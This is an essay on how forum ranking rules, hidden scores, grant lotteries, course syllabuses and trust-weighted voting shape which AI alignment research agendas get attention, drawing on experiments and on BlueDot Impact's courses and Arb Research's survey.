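The list ordered by latest vote gave more accurate results than the list ordered by popularity. The correlation between votes and appeal was 0.69 and 0.70 in two runs, compared with 0.53 and 0.56 for the popularity list and 0.36 for a list in a fixed order. The popularity list had nearly stopped changing after about 50 people, so a more appealing story lower down had little chance to catch up. Among the most appealing quarter of the stories, votes in the two runs correlated at 0.81 under the latest-vote rule but only 0.34 under the popularity rule.

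The popularity list was better for its readers, though. For most of them, at least 40% of the first 20 stories were among the most appealing fifth, compared with about 20% expected from a random list. Most people with the latest-vote list saw fewer of these stories than that 40%. The latest-vote rule was therefore the worst for showing people what they like, even though it was the best for measuring it. On a real forum, it would also be easy to exploit, because a single vote from a friend could return a post to the top.

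Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, tested a rule that ranks items by recommendations divided by views. A post that 12 of its 20 readers recommend would rank above one that 30 of 100 recommend. They recruited 1,621 people through online adverts and showed each person ten science stories. Each person could read one story and recommend it. As in Music Lab, they split participants into separate worlds, with four worlds of about 100 people for each rule.

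| Order of the stories | Popularity shown | Average share of the top story | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recommendations first | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| Highest recommendation rate first | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| Highest recommendation rate first | No | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random | No | 19% | 0.35 |

Under the popularity rule, a different story won in each of the four worlds, and two of the winners were of low quality by the experiment's measure. When the list ranked stories by recommendation rate but still showed their popularity, the same two stories, similar in quality, took first place in all four worlds. Outcomes also differed significantly less between worlds. Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that the unpredictability comes from how a site uses social influence, not from the influence itself.

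This conclusion goes further than the experiment's design allows. The experiment calculated each story's recommendation rate from all 16 worlds combined, so at any moment every world using this rule had the same order. That alone would make the worlds more alike. A real forum has only one world and would have to estimate the rate from far fewer readers. However, a story's position had no detectable effect on whether people recommended it after opening it, which gives some reassurance about using the recommendation rate as a measure.

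Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues (2015) proved in *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* that ranking products by quality eventually gives the best one the whole market in their model. That is ideal for someone choosing a single song, but a research field may need more than one agenda.

A forum could also keep ranking posts by votes but correct for position. Lerman and Hogg found that a story at the top got about five times as much attention as one lower down. At that ratio, twenty votes at the top are equivalent to four lower down, so a post with eight votes lower down has done better. Dzhoha, Vlasov and colleagues (2024) report in *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* that a correction for position at the online shop Zalando spread views and clicks more evenly over the products without reducing engagement or financial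 results. Research tools could use the same method. In *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018) delivered ten million recommendations of related articles, some in shuffled order, and found that clicks depended strongly on rank.

### When scarcity helps

Popularity ranking can favour a small agenda. Suppose a forum has 18 posts on interpretability and two on agent foundations, with 45 readers who prefer interpretability and ten who prefer agent foundations. If each reader votes for one post on their preferred topic, the interpretability posts average 2.5 votes and the agent foundations posts average five. The agent foundations posts rise to the top, where they also attract readers with no preference.

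Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019) named this effect in *The Few-get-richer* and tested it with 786 people, who each chose one of 20 pictures of cats and dogs. Either 17 or three of the pictures showed dogs, and these started at the bottom. When the order stayed fixed, the dog pictures attracted 44% of the clicks if there were 17 of them and 27% if there were three. When popular pictures moved up, those shares were 53% and 71%.

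The evidence that a minority's favourites can win comes from simulations, in which the effect persisted when seven times as many users preferred the more numerous class. The experiment doesn't show this, because dog lovers made up 55% of its participants. The effect requires readers to recognise the class at a glance and scroll down to find it.

Germano and colleagues warn that adding more items from a small class to a popularity-ranked list could reduce the total attention the class receives, because its supporters' clicks are spread too thinly for any item to rise. A forum that reserves slots for a neglected agenda might therefore do better to show two of its posts than ten, since supporters' votes would also be split among fewer posts.

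### Hiding the score

Hiding scores removes the sign of what others think but doesn't change the list itself. *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* proposed hiding karma and agreement scores for the first hour after a comment appears, so that one early strong vote could not influence the next voters.

Since 2013, Reddit has let moderators hide comment scores for up to a day. In *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, Tausczik and Cupani (2020) looked at 226 communities on software and data science. Of these, 34 used the setting, and half of those hid scores for an hour or less. Tausczik and Cupani matched the 34 with 34 similar communities that showed scores.

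| | Scores visible | Scores hidden at first |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with at least one reply | 71% | 80% |
| Replies with links, per post | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Blocks of code in replies, per post | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Poor replies, per post | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Tausczik and Cupani suggest that hiding scores makes it easier to join a discussion, because a comment depends less on a high rating to get attention. They suggest it may also remove a reward for replies that take work, such as writing code. If so, a research forum should worry about losing its most valuable comments, since those also take effort. But moderators chose whether to hide scores, and the communities that hid them had about twice as many moderators before the study matched communities for comparison. A reply counted as poor if moderators deleted it, so stricter moderation could explain some of the difference in poor replies between communities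 that hid scores and those that didn't. The study also didn't measure whether hiding scores made votes a better guide to quality.

The discussion site Tildes hid the vote counts on all comments for about a week and then asked users what they thought. In *Comment vote counts are now visible again*, some said they had written more naturally and felt less urge to argue with popular comments. Others missed knowing whether anyone had read their comments. One user suggested displaying votes only up to a low ceiling, such as ten, so readers could see that a comment had some support without being able to compare 11 votes with 62.

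LessWrong users raised other drawbacks of hiding scores. One often gives a strong upvote to comments that have been unfairly downvoted, which is impossible without seeing the score. Another hid all scores, lost much of their motivation to read the site, and turned them back on about a week later. A third looks harder for flaws in posts with high karma because those posts could mislead more people, and hiding scores would weaken this useful scrutiny. The proposal's author came to favour a compromise that shows karma above a comment, to help people decide whether to read it, and the agreement score below.

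An hour may also be too short a time to hide scores. In the Reddit communities, only 48% of comments arrived within an hour of the post, and few people can read a long technical post and check its argument in that time. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) found that a random vote affected a Reddit post's final score about equally whether the researchers cast it early or after a delay. A forum could instead hide a post's score until, say, 20 people have voted. But the votes would still determine the post's position, and readers can infer a good deal from that.

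### Drawing lots for grants

Funders can also use random selection to award grants. In a partial lottery, a panel funds the strongest applications, rejects the weakest and draws lots among those it can't rank. If a funder can support 20 of 100 applications, the panel might fund ten clear winners and reject 60. Each of the remaining 30 then has a one-in-three chance of getting one of the last ten grants, whether or not its topic is fashionable.

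The Health Research Council of New Zealand uses a lottery to choose among eligible proposals for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional research. Most applicants surveyed accepted this lottery, but fewer wanted one for other kinds of funding. The British Academy reported a more diverse group of winners after it introduced a partial lottery for small grants, though a change in who applied could have contributed. Neither result shows that lotteries fund better research.

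A lottery that covers too many applications ignores useful information from reviewers. Wang's study of rejected conference papers found that reviewers' scores still predicted later citations, so panels' scores are probably informative in the middle of their rankings too. A lottery also can't help an agenda whose supporters never apply. But because it picks winners by chance, it allows a fair comparison between winners and losers. After ten rounds, the funder in the example could compare 100 winners with 200 losers to learn how much a grant changes a career.

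### A trial for an alignment forum

LessWrong has had one small randomised test of early votes. In 2013 the writer gwern reported using a second account to upvote or downvote posts by eight authors at random, each time with a stock comment explaining the vote. After a month, the two groups differed by about 10 karma, which could easily have been chance in such a small sample. In the discussion of hidden scores, one commenter reported spending hundreds of hours on randomised tests on social platforms and learning almost nothing useful.

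Experiments that randomise users are difficult because the users share the same posts, votes and comments. If half of them can't see scores, their votes still change what the other half sees. A forum can avoid much of this problem by randomising posts instead.

Suppose a forum gets 1,200 alignment posts a year. Each week it could pick five new posts at random and use its two reserved slots to give them 400 extra views each, for a total of 260 posts a year. It could also toss a separate coin for every post to decide whether to hide its score for the first day. Moderators would still remove spam, and the forum would publish its analysis plan before starting.

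In the first week, the forum would record how many people opened each post, how many reached the end and how many voted. It would record karma after a month and nominations in the annual review after a year or more. It would count citations and follow-up studies after at least two years, the period over which Feenberg and colleagues found an effect of list position. If 14% of ordinary posts are nominated, as on LessWrong in 2024, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 22% among the promoted posts.

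More nominations could mean only that more people remembered the post, so the trial also needs a measure of merit that doesn't depend on popularity. Specialists from several research agendas could rate a random sample of posts without seeing names, scores or comments. If hiding scores makes votes more accurate, karma should match these ratings more closely.

Detecting an improvement would be expensive. If the correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.55, a sample of 200 posts would show the difference only about a quarter of the time, while 800 posts would show it nearly 80% of the time. With three half-hour readings per post, rating 800 posts would take 1,200 hours, and the forum would probably have to pay its raters.

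Promoted posts also take readers away from other posts, which makes the slots look more useful than they are. To measure this, the forum could switch the slots off in randomly chosen weeks and compare how much people read in total and how many posts reached at least 100 readers. That would lengthen the trial, since fewer posts would get the extra views each year.

The specialists' ratings would then help to interpret the nominations. If the extra views led to nominations mainly for posts that the specialists rated highly, the slots would be helping readers find good work they had missed. But if poorly rated posts gained just as many nominations, recognition would still depend on luck, because it would follow from which posts happened to be given the slots.

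## Do reading lists and curators widen attention or narrow it?

Random slots suit readers willing to look at whatever a page offers, but newcomers usually want someone who knows the field to tell them where to start. In *How educational courses help build fields*, a co-founder of BlueDot Impact recalls that in 2020 the usual advice was to read everything on the Alignment Forum or talk to researchers. Beginners couldn't tell important posts from half-baked ones, and researchers had to explain the same basics to each newcomer.

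A curator can recommend a paper that nobody has voted for, which no popularity ranking would do. But if thousands of newcomers follow the same curator, they all miss whatever that curator missed.

### Who chooses what newcomers read

The BlueDot courses grew out of a reading group in Cambridge, where Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student, helped write an introductory syllabus. When the pandemic moved the course online, 230 people applied for its second round. Its successor, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, is free and takes 30 hours, in online discussion groups of about eight people, each led by an expert. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and calls its courses the main entry point into the field. It also introduces promising participants to employers and to the people who run fellowships such as MATS and ARENA.

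Landes (2026) explains in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* that other groups can reuse BlueDot's syllabus without asking. TAISI, which runs a fellowship in Toronto, describes its reading list as almost a copy of BlueDot's alignment curriculum. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group, has its own syllabus but also assigns BlueDot's introduction to scalable oversight. Someone who finds the same article on all three lists could easily mistake what is mostly one recommendation for three independent ones.

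These lists change often. MIT AI Alignment published separate versions for spring and summer 2026. According to BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision*, the organisation interviewed more than 50 experts and began hiring specialists to redesign its courses from late 2025, because OpenAI's o3 model had shown that AI was advancing faster. In one of its lessons, *The Hugging Face Incident and the System Card*, students already analyse OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra. Forum moderators, such as those who choose LessWrong's "Curated" posts, are probably the fastest curators.

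Surveys of the field are slower and much broader. Arb Research's yearly review, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), covers work on about 70 agendas from the twelve months to 30 November 2025. The team searched arXiv for terms such as "AI safety", collected all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and went through every Alignment Forum post. A language model helped filter more than 3,000 links before people checked and sorted them. About 50 researchers then had a chance to correct the parts they knew best.

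This procedure finds far more than a front page does, but it could still miss a paper by an unknown author who uses different vocabulary. Arb Research concedes that it mostly captures work on problems that are already clear enough to write a paper about. Coefficient Giving funded the survey and also funds some of the agendas in it, though nothing suggests that this affected the selection.

AI assistance caused errors in at least one entry. A commenter reported that the entry on their team's work listed three outputs under invented titles and cited a critique that didn't exist. Judging by the placeholder link, this was the entry on "neglected approaches", an agenda that looks for good ideas others have overlooked. Few readers know such an agenda well enough to notice a mistake.

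Other surveys divide the field differently. One postdoctoral researcher wrote *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) and warns that it probably favours familiar areas. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) had many contributors and starts with how to assess risk.

### One course compared with one survey

The table compares the outputs in Arb Research's survey with the current BlueDot syllabus. The totals sum the counts for 74 entries and exclude the section on individual companies. Some papers appear in more than one entry.

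| Part of the survey | Agendas | Outputs | Place in the BlueDot course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, monitoring and controlling models from outside | 25 | 222 | Most of two units |
| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | One unit |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | 12 | 183 | One unit |
| Theory, including agent foundations | 9 | 65 | No lesson of its own |
| Systems of many agents, and whose values to follow | 6 | 62 | At least one introductory reading |
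| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 5 | 25 | Introductory reading, with more as options |
| Designs meant to be safe from the start | 3 | 13 | No lesson of its own |

The first three rows contain 79% of the outputs, and nearly all the lessons on methods cover them. A 30-hour course almost has to concentrate its time this way, since dividing it equally among 74 agendas would leave 24 minutes for each. The course also covers subjects the survey leaves out, such as AI-enabled coups and pandemics, which appear in BlueDot Impact's *Building defences*.

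Within those three rows, the syllabus doesn't simply follow the number of papers. Work on sparse autoencoders and similar methods has 44 outputs, more than any other agenda except red-teaming, but BlueDot Impact's *Interpretability in practice* lists Anthropic's best-known paper on them only as optional reading. Its core readings are on probes, monitoring a model's written reasoning, and auditing models for hidden goals. One of the four core readings in BlueDot Impact's *How does AI think?* is a critique of mechanistic interpretability, and several more critiques are optional. AI control, with 22 outputs, is prominent in BlueDot Impact's *Assuming harm*.

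None of this shows that the course influences what people study. Even if most graduates went on to work on evaluations and few on theory, we couldn't tell whether the syllabus had steered them or BlueDot had written it to match the available jobs. According to a May 2024 headline on BlueDot Impact's *Blog*, the share of people from its 2022 alignment course who work on AI safety rose from 5% to 37%, but they had applied because the subject interested them, and some would have found such jobs anyway. In their essay, the co-founder acknowledges that nobody can know what participants would have done without the course.

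### An experiment with Wikipedia

The best causal evidence that a reference source shapes research comes from chemistry. For *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2017), Thompson and Hanley paid doctoral students to write 43 Wikipedia articles on graduate-level topics that the encyclopedia lacked. In January 2015 they uploaded a randomly chosen half and held back the rest. The uploaded articles, or the pages that absorbed them, averaged more than 4,400 views a month.

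They then compared each article's wording with that of papers in 50 leading chemistry journals, using a similarity score that gives more weight to rare words. They compared papers from the six months before the upload with papers from a six-month period that began three months after it. For the articles they held back, average similarity fell by 0.077 percentage points, because scientific language drifts over time. For the uploaded articles it rose by 0.041 points. The difference is the effect of being on Wikipedia:

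0.041 − (−0.077) = 0.118 points

Thompson and Hanley estimate that this amounts to about one in every 830 meaningful words, or roughly five words in a typical chemistry paper. The effect on any one paper is small, but a single article can affect thousands of papers.

The wording changed in introductions, results and conclusions. The study detected no effect on methods sections, where a change in the research itself should be easiest to see. Thompson and Hanley note that chemists may plan their experiments more than nine months before they publish, so the study could have missed a slower effect. The study therefore shows that a reference source changes how scientists describe their work and relate it to other work, but not that it changes which problems they choose.

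Papers referenced in the uploaded articles received about 21% more citations than those referenced in the withheld articles. The comparison included only 107 papers, so the difference could easily be chance, and the true effect could even be negative. Page views seemed to increase citations most for papers that already had many. Thompson and Hanley take this as a sign that scientists cite what they judge important, but it would also mean that a reference source can widen existing citation gaps.

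The change in wording was largest among authors in the richest countries, and the study found no clear effect in the poorest. Scientists there may have been unable to read the journals the articles cited. The topics also came from textbooks and syllabuses at universities such as Harvard and Cambridge, so they may have been less relevant elsewhere.

A second round with 45 econometrics articles produced no clear overall effect. Those articles had only about 100 views a month, so few researchers could have seen them.

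A course might have a larger effect than an encyclopedia, because its readers spend hours on each topic and many haven't yet chosen what to work on. Nobody seems to have tested this, but BlueDot could by giving randomly chosen discussion groups an extra lesson on a small agenda. If 5% of participants would normally start a project on that agenda and the lesson raised this to 8%, the test would need about 1,100 people with the lesson and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because members of a group influence one another, the actual number would be somewhat higher.

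### Rescue and shared blind spots

Curators can draw attention to research, such as AI control, that is hard to find by other routes. AI control was almost absent from Silva and Oduro's conference count, so a newcomer who relied on conference programmes would barely have noticed it, but anyone who takes the BlueDot or MIT course will encounter it.

In early 2023, the BlueDot course offered agent foundations as an alternative to governance in the seventh week, with about 100 minutes of material, according to Reynolds, in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*. A later version of the course has no unit on it. A commenter on the co-founder's essay thought the change reasonable, because theory is less urgent if advanced AI will arrive soon and because most beginners wouldn't get much from a week of it. These are good reasons for a single course, but groups that copy the syllabus also copy the omission,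 and a student with a talent for theory may never hear of agent foundations.

To see how much copying matters, suppose that 200 papers are worth a newcomer's time and that a list has room for 20. If five groups use one list, their students read 20 papers between them. If five curators each choose 20 at random, their lists cover about

200 × (1 − 0.9^5) = 82 papers

Real curators' lists would overlap more than that, since curators agree about some papers. If all five curators chose the same ten papers and picked their other ten at random, their lists would cover about 55 different papers.

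The ten shared papers are useful because people can criticise a field's ideas more easily when they have read the same accounts of them. The co-founder's essay lists this among the main benefits of a course. It is harder to justify having the next ten papers on everybody's list too.

### Several curators

The simplest way to reduce shared blind spots is to add curators. If each has a 30% chance of overlooking a good agenda, five independent curators will all overlook it only about 0.2% of the time. If the other four copy the first, the chance that all five overlook it stays at 30%.

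This already happens to some extent. *Self study*, a directory of courses, includes material from Google DeepMind, the French centre CeSIA, the Center for AI Safety, BlueDot and Harvard. Some courses have a distinct emphasis; for example, the one in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) concentrates on measurement and scale. The commenter who noticed the missing unit on agent foundations was thinking of creating a separate course on conceptual alignment.

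Having several independent lists means that several people have to do similar work, and newcomers have to choose among lists before they know enough to compare them, so they may just take the most popular one. An organisation could also promote its own research through several lists that look independent. Curators could guard against accidental copying by drafting their lists before looking at anyone else's and marking any items they later borrow. They would also need to avoid asking the same AI model for suggestions.

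### Ranking within topics

Forums could protect small agendas by ranking posts within each topic before merging the lists. Suppose three interpretability posts have 120, 90 and 60 karma, and two agent foundations posts have 30 and 20. Ranking all five by karma puts both agent foundations posts at the bottom. If the forum instead takes the top post from each topic, then the second from each, and so on, the order becomes 120, 30, 90, 20, 60. A reader who looks at only three posts now sees one on agent foundations.

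Ranking posts within their topic corrects for the size of the topic's audience, but it puts the best post on a weak topic above the second-best post on a strong one. Authors could exploit it by inventing a narrow topic in which their post has no competition. One user proposed a version for the EA Forum that would combine a post's ranks across categories, and recognized that posts with several tags would have an unfair advantage. Moderators would have to check the tags, which would give them more influence over what people read.

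No research forum seems to have tried the full method. The EA Forum has a separate section for community posts, and LessWrong boosts two tags by default. The EA Forum's staff also piloted subforums on subjects such as bioethics and forecasting, but closed them after concluding they were unlikely to draw discussion away from existing chat groups. Several users hadn't known the subforums existed.

### Trust-weighted votes

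Volunteers at Alignment Ecosystem Development built EigenKarma, which replaces the single public score with a different score for each reader. When a reader upvotes someone's work, the system treats the upvote as a small sign of trust in that person and passes some of that trust on to the people they have upvoted.

For example, suppose a reader has upvoted Ana three times and Ben once, so that Ana gets 75% of the reader's trust and Ben 25%. If half of Ana's share passes to Chloe, the only person Ana has upvoted, a vote from Chloe has a weight of

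0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375

A thousand fake accounts have no weight unless someone in the reader's network has upvoted them. Grantmakers could also start from a chosen group, such as interpretability researchers, and see whose work that group trusts. This would help with technical posts that few people can judge, because the opinions of those few would no longer be outnumbered by everyone else's.

But a newcomer whom nobody has upvoted is invisible, however good their work is. When the developers presented the system in early 2023, one commenter worried about gatekeeping, groupthink and polarisation. Privacy is another problem, because anyone could open a blank account, upvote one person and see roughly whom that person trusts. An attacker could also try to win over or compromise one well-connected user. The developers expected that if everyone used the system, many people would gather around charismatic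 leaders, though they thought such groups would stay cut off from better judges.

If many readers trust the same few researchers, EigenKarma could strengthen deference instead of reducing it. The developers tested it with Apart Research and a few other communities, but don't seem to have published a comparison with ordinary karma.

### Reserved places and paid reviews

A curator can also reserve places for older or neglected work. LessWrong's recommender already has quotas by age, and a forum can fill reserved slots at random. A course can set aside an extra hour for neglected agendas. If one in a hundred participants found a suitable agenda that way, the course would use 100 hours of participants' time, or two and a half working weeks, for each person who found one. That seems reasonable for a decision that could affect years of research.

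It is hard to decide which agendas are neglected, since most researchers can argue that their own deserves more attention. Counting an agenda's outputs in a survey is more objective, but an agenda may have few because people tried it and it failed. Arb Research keeps a "graveyard" of inactive agendas, which could help curators check for this.

Prizes for reviewing overlooked papers could help identify the valuable ones. If a sponsor paid $200 for each of 100 reviews and five of the papers turned out to be valuable, each discovery would cost $4,000, much less than a typical research project. But if only enthusiastic reviews won, reviewers would exaggerate, and authors could ask friends to "discover" their work. To prevent this, the sponsor could choose the papers at random, pay the same for negative reviews, and have a second specialist check a sample. No one appears to have tested such a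 prize on alignment papers.

Finding a good paper helps only if people then read about it. Thompson and Hanley paid $100 each for new Wikipedia articles. The chemistry articles influenced later papers, but the econometrics articles, which few people read, had no clear effect. A sponsor should therefore publish the best reviews where newcomers already look, such as in a popular course.
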